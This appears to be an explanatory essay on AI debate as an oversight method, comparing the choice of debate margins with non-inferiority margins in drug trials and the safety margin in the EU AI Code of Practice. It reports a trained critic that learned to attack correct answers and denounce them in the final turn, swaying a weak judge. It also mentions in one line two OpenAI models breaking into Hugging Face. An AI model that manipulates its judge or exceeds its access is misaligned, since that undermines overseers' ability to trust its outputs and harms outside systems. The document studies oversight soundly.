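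In their test, the judge was an image classifier, and the largest computation consulted it about 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of those answers. Verifying was faster than running the whole computation only when the computation consulted the judge more than about seven million times, and at the largest size it was eight times faster. The prover still had to run the entire computation.

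### Experiments with trained debaters

Nobody appears to have trained debaters with stakes that grow by ρ, or to have compared different values of ρ. Guan and Hou (2026) came closest in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. More capable models stood in for the judge.

The training mostly failed. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, the prover's average reward was usually negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. With the larger models, the prover's reward stayed close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level.

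Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium may not lead ordinary training methods to that equilibrium. They may be right, but their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and a prover that can't write relevant subclaims has no stable argument to defend. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's labels instead of using the debate's own rewards, and they don't describe stakes that grow from round to round. Even with the right stakes, a ρ of 4 and two levels would guarantee an honest prover only 1/64, which would be hard to see in rewards this noisy.

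Experiments with simpler debates have gone better. In the forum post *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, one model proposes a solution to a competition maths problem, another criticises it, and a judge model decides. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and, with the weaker of two judge models, ended higher than when the proposer trained on the judge's verdict without a critic.

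But the critic also learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the weaker judge increasingly believed it. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with a solution and then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Neither debater breaks a claim into subclaims, so the experiment doesn't test stability. It does show that a real judge's errors can depend on what the debaters say, whereas the theorems treat the judge's answer to a given question as fixed.

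Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* approximates training by sampling many solutions and criticisms and selecting the most successful ones. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting better criticisms as well made no measurable difference. Arcadia Alignment lists debates that split claims recursively as a next step.

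UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes experiments that follow the theory more closely. Earlier work with language models used protocols similar to the original recursive debate, and the agenda suggests implementing the newer probabilistic ones. It also proposes testing how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice, since designers may be unable to prove that their methods are stable.

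In the maths experiment, a run of 100 training steps cost about $250 and included 51,200 debates. Suppose debates under the protocol by Li and colleagues cost the same, although three levels of subclaims would probably make them more expensive. A prover that lied as skilfully as possible in all 51,200 would lose about 800 times at a ρ of 4, or once for every 31 cents spent. At a ρ of 11, it would lose about 38 times, or once for every $6.50.

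## Who chooses the margin in drug trials and AI safety rules

A designer who sets ρ to 11 instead of 4 lets honest provers win on narrower majorities, but catching lies then takes more work. We can calculate this tradeoff mathematically, but the calculation doesn't determine which setting people should prefer. The choice is more contentious when it affects whether a drug or an AI model is released, because the people who would profit from approval often help set the standard for it.

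Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They often judge non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

### How much worse a new drug may be

Companies often test new drugs against a placebo. In heart attack trials, this would mean withholding a treatment that saves lives, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug might be safer, cheaper or easier to take, and patients might accept a slightly weaker effect in return.

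A wide non-inferiority margin makes it easier for a drug to pass because it allows a larger loss of effect, whereas demanding a wide margin in a debate makes a verdict harder to reach.

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of a disease where the old drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo 30%. A new drug that cured 10 percentage points fewer patients than the old one would be no better than a placebo, so the margin can't exceed 10 points. If patients should keep at least half of the old drug's benefit, the margin is 5 points.

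A trial can only estimate the difference between two drugs, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values. The new drug passes if the largest loss in that range is below the margin. Suppose the range for its cure rate runs from 1 point better to 7 points worse. With the same data, the drug fails if the margin is 5 points and passes if it is 10.

### A statistical limit and a clinical judgment

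The FDA derives the margin in two steps. It first uses earlier trials to estimate M1, the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo. It then chooses M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, which cannot exceed M1.

The heart attack drug reteplase was compared with streptokinase, which had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in earlier trials, with a confidence interval that started at 2.1. The FDA cautiously took 2.1 as M1 and required a new drug to keep at least half of this benefit. That made M2 1.05 points, which allowed nearly one extra death for every 95 patients. Reteplase passed, and the FDA approved it.

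Judgment also affects M1, because someone has to decide which earlier trials count. Researchers tested aspirin after heart attacks in six large trials. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo. When the FDA pooled all six, it could not rule out that aspirin had no effect on deaths, so there was no M1 and no usable margin. Pooling only the five favourable trials would suggest that aspirin reduces deaths by at least about 9%. The FDA considers it invalid to leave out the largest trial without a good clinical or scientific reason.

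### A failed trial that passes with a wider margin

The cancer drug Xeloda shows how much can depend on M2. Its maker compared it with a standard drug combination, 5-FU and leucovorin, in two trials on patients with advanced colorectal cancer. The FDA used ten earlier trials to estimate how much adding leucovorin had improved survival, and required Xeloda to keep at least half of that improvement.

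The FDA combined the old and new results in a single test. Let x be the logarithm of the death rate on Xeloda divided by the rate on the standard treatment, and h the logarithm of the death rate without leucovorin divided by the rate with it. Their standard errors are s and t. If f is the share of the old benefit that the new drug may lose, the drug passes when

(x − f × h) / √(s² + f² × t²) < −1.96.

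In the first trial, x was −0.004 and s was 0.087. The earlier trials gave an h of 0.234 and a t of about 0.075. With f at 50%, the left side is −1.28, so Xeloda fails. The left side reaches −1.96 only when f is about 90%. Patients on the two treatments survived almost equally long, but the trial was too small to rule out a large loss.

Xeloda passed the second trial at 50%. The FDA then calculated that the first trial could rule out a loss of more than 90% of the old benefit, and the second a loss of more than 39%, and it relaxed its requirement. This was reasonable given the evidence as a whole, because more tumours had responded to Xeloda and it was chemically similar to 5-FU. But a 90% allowance on its own would accept a drug that keeps only a tenth of the old benefit.

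M1 limits how far anyone can usefully widen a margin. The trial of the anticoagulant ximelagatran had to rule out a rate of strokes and related events 38% higher than on warfarin, the existing drug, but it could not rule out a rate 112% higher. Ximelagatran would have failed even without any requirement to preserve part of warfarin's benefit, because the limit would then have been M1, which was 90%.

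### What each side gains

A wide margin is attractive mainly because it allows a smaller trial. The next table uses the FDA's example with cure rates of 40% and 30% to show roughly how many patients a trial needs for a 90% chance of success if the two drugs are equally good.

| Share of the old benefit to keep | Margin | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5 points | 4,000 |
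| 60% | 4 points | 6,300 |
| 80% | 2 points | 25,000 |

The FDA admits that 50% is a typical choice partly because keeping 60% or more would require impractically large trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter and holds that difficulty recruiting enough patients doesn't justify a wider margin, according to *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024). The EMA is right that recruitment problems don't make a weaker drug any less harmful. But if the margin is too narrow for anyone to run the trial, patients may never get a drug with fewer side effects.

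Companies gain from wide margins because their trials cost less and their drugs pass more often. Patients who can't tolerate the old drug may also gain, but those who do well on it have more to lose. The FDA describes a "powerful tendency to be conservative" because a wrong approval puts an ineffective drug on the market.

In comments on the 2010 draft of the guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, argued that the FDA should drop M2 and that meeting M1 should be enough. A company that tests its drug against a placebo only has to show some effect, and EFSPI saw no reason to demand more when the comparison is with another drug. It said the decision about how much benefit to preserve was subjective and often poorly understood.

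Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA kept M2 without a new definition. The FDA mainly argues that if it is unethical to deny patients a life-saving drug during a trial, it is usually also unethical to approve a replacement that loses most of the benefit. EFSPI is right that no calculation can produce M2, but dropping M2 would also be a judgment, because it would make almost any loss acceptable as long as some effect remains. A draft EMA guideline lists beating a hypothetical placebo and being non-inferior to an existing drug as separate aims, which at least makes a trial's aim clear.

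### Fixing the margin before seeing the data

The FDA expects researchers to specify the margin before a trial. If they could choose it afterwards, they could set it just above the largest plausible loss, and almost every trial would succeed. When a trial fails to show that a new drug is better, they can't then pick a margin and claim that the drug is at least not much worse.

The FDA is somewhat flexible about M2. It may accept a trial that rules out a 52% loss when the limit was 50%, because the drug clearly has an effect and nobody thinks the two percentage points matter much. It would rarely make such an exception for M1.

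A margin can be fixed in advance and still be far too wide, so readers need to know the reasons for it, which many published trials don't give. Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010), in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 97.8% of 232 drug trials stated their margin but only 45.7% explained how they had determined it. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found that 42.1% of 273 trials published from 2000 to 2015 explained how they had determined theirs.

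Reporting on margins has improved somewhat. In *Non-Inferiority Trials* (2024), Sengul, Escobar and colleagues found that 36.7% of 316 trials from 2014 reported a rationale for their margin, compared with 56.8% of 507 trials from 2019. The share that cited patients' values rose from 0.3% to 20.7%. But only about 5% of the 2019 trials reported how much of the old treatment's benefit their margin would preserve.

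Totton and colleagues examined 114 publicly funded trials in the UK, where company profits are less of a factor. Of these, 54% justified their margin, 21% did not, and the rest had too little documentation to tell. Of the 62 trials with a justification, 49 did so on the grounds that a loss within the margin would be clinically unimportant, often after consultation with clinicians (30 trials) or patients (20). Only six combined clinical and statistical reasons. A margin set without statistical reasons may be wider than the old treatment's whole effect, and then a successful trial doesn't show that the new treatment works.

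### How a series of acceptable losses adds up

Even a well-chosen margin limits the loss in only one trial. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, small losses can accumulate (researchers call this biocreep) until the latest drug is no better than a placebo.

In the FDA's example, the original drug cures 40% of patients. If each successor cures 2 percentage points fewer than the drug before it, the fifth cures 30%, the same as the placebo. In a trial with 4,000 patients and a margin of 5 points, each successor has about a 49% chance of passing. A given series of five has only about a 3% chance of passing every trial, but companies test many drugs.

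Poorly run trials make this worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The switching mixes the two groups and makes the drugs look more alike. In a placebo trial, the same switching would make it harder for a drug to pass.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials. In the example, a successor would then have to stay within 5 points of the original drug's 40%, so the third one, at 34%, should fail. But uncertainty accumulates with every comparison. If doctors still use the original drug, testing each new one directly against it is safer.

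It is less clear how much biocreep has happened in practice. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes in its title that margins don't prevent treatments from getting worse on average. This doesn't mean that treatments do get worse, since a margin also allows new drugs that are better than the old ones.

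### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build weapons. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

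Under the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". This margin is a buffer, so widening it makes it harder for a model to pass. It has to allow for three sources of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
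- The tests may have missed some of its abilities.
- People may get around the safeguards.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number or formula. For example, a developer might consider a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a certain set of tasks. Testers may have missed 10 percentage points of its ability by using poor prompts, and later improvements may add 5 more, so the developer would treat a measured score of 45% as dangerous.

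The weak point is the source of the 10 and the 5. The FDA can estimate M1 from trials on thousands of patients. AI developers have far fewer cases in which someone tested a model and later learned what it could really do. The Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, and this record should improve if developers keep track of it.

The developer chooses the margin, applies it and decides whether to proceed. Before putting the model on the market, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must detail the safety margin, state when the justification would no longer hold, and state whether outsiders influenced the decision.

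The measure on safety margins does not require developers to set the margin before testing the model. They must adopt a general safety framework at least two weeks before release, but they can revise it later if they record the reasons. This makes it easier to fit the margin to the results than under the FDA's approach.

The Code also lets developers compare a new model with an earlier "safe reference model". As with drugs, such comparisons could drift if each model became the reference for the next. Developers must explain in the report why the reference model is safe, which provides some protection if the AI Office examines their reasons closely.

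### Asking whether a danger can be ruled out

Several developers had their own safety frameworks before the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's requirements on risk thresholds.

Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the level of ability that the company considers dangerous. A model that crosses an alert threshold may still be safe, but the early warning gives the developer time to investigate and prepare safeguards.

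Another approach is to ask whether a dangerous ability can be ruled out, instead of whether it is present. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and filters against a narrow range of weapons-related requests.

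Requiring a developer to rule out an ability before it releases a model without extra safeguards errs on the side of caution, because every case in the undecided band then needs the safeguards. If they were required only once the ability had been shown to be present, the developer could release the model without them in all of those cases.

The rule still has a sharp cutoff, because someone must decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger. It is also hard to meet, for the same reason that a debate can support a warning about rare failures more easily than a claim that there are none. As models improve, developers will probably be able to rule out fewer dangers, and the safeguards will also block some harmless requests from researchers.

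### Who can contest the choice

A drug company proposes its own margin, but the FDA can reject it or refuse to approve the drug. AI developers in the EU faced no comparable check until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

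Other people can raise objections too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes three channels: one for the public, one for companies that build products on a developer's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. But a complainant may not know what margin the developer used, because confidentiality rules cover the information developers send to the AI Office.

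The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission may not have enough people to examine many margins in detail. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission also depends on what developers tell it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog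 post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Developers can do some of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A margin is more credible if the bonuses of the people who check it don't depend on the model's release.

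### Comparing the possible choosers

The same conflicts would arise if people used AI debate to settle such questions. Five parties could choose the margin:

| Who chooses | What they know | What they gain | When they would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who needs the answer | What a mistake would cost them | A margin that suits their own situation | Before the debate, if someone asks |
| Designer | How ρ affects training and computing costs | Cheaper training, or more questions answered | Before seeing any argument |
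| Prover | Which arguments it can defend | A margin that its preferred answer just meets | While preparing its answer |
| Judge | The evidence in one debate | A case that is easy to decide | After hearing the arguments |
| Regulator | Reports from many developers, but few details of each model | Fewer public failures | Before testing, and again at release |

The prover is the worst choice to set the margin. If 55 of 99 papers support a claim, a prover arguing for yes can propose a simple majority as the standard, and a prover arguing for no can propose 60%. Either answer is correct under the standard proposed for it. A judge who chooses the standard after the debate has the same freedom, and may use it without noticing.

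A drug company is in much the same position as the prover. Letting it propose a margin is tolerable because it has to do so before the trial and because the FDA can object. The Code gives AI developers a similar role but restricts the timing less.

The person who needs the answer knows best what is at stake, but may ignore harm to others. For example, a company that wants to release a model wouldn't suffer most of the harm if the model helped someone build a weapon. When mistakes mainly affect outsiders, a regulator is a better choice to set the margin. But a regulator may be too cautious, because people harmed by an approved product are easier to identify than people who would have benefited from a rejected one.

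The designer has to translate the choice into a value of ρ, but has no special knowledge of what mistakes cost.

### Letting the costs of mistakes decide

One way to reduce everyone's discretion is to derive the margin from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a be the harm from wrongly approving something and r the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Approval does less expected harm when the chance that approval is right exceeds

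a / (a + r).

If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the approver should be at least 90% sure that approval is right before granting it. If it is 99 times as bad, the approver should be at least 99% sure.

The designer could use these figures to calculate a margin instead of guessing which one people want. Suppose a judge estimates the share of papers that support a claim, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and had no reason beforehand to expect one share more than another. To be 90% sure of a majority, the judge needs an estimate of at least 56.4%. At that share, a majority vote has a ρ of 8.8. To be 99% sure, the judge needs at least 61.6%, where ρ is 5.3.

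The FDA also allows a wider margin when a drug has fewer serious side effects or when treatment failure is reversible, because the same loss of effect does less harm overall in those cases.

One objection to basing the margin on harms is that people weigh harms differently, and no medical data can settle who is right. Suppose a new heart drug prevents three severe bleeds in every 100 patients but may cause some additional deaths. Someone who considers a death as bad as three bleeds would accept up to one extra death per 100 patients, but someone who considers it as bad as 30 bleeds would accept only one per 1,000. The second margin is a tenth as wide, so a trial that tests it needs about 100 times as many patients.

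For AI models, even the size of the harm is uncertain. A developer and a regulator might agree on how to weigh deaths against lost research but still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster.

Putting numbers on the costs can still narrow the disagreement. If one side thinks wrong approvals are three times as bad as wrong rejections and the other thinks they are 20 times as bad, the first requires 75% confidence to approve and the second requires 95%. Both would approve at 97% and reject at 60% without settling the ratio. Between 75% and 95%, the decision depends on whose estimate of the costs is used.
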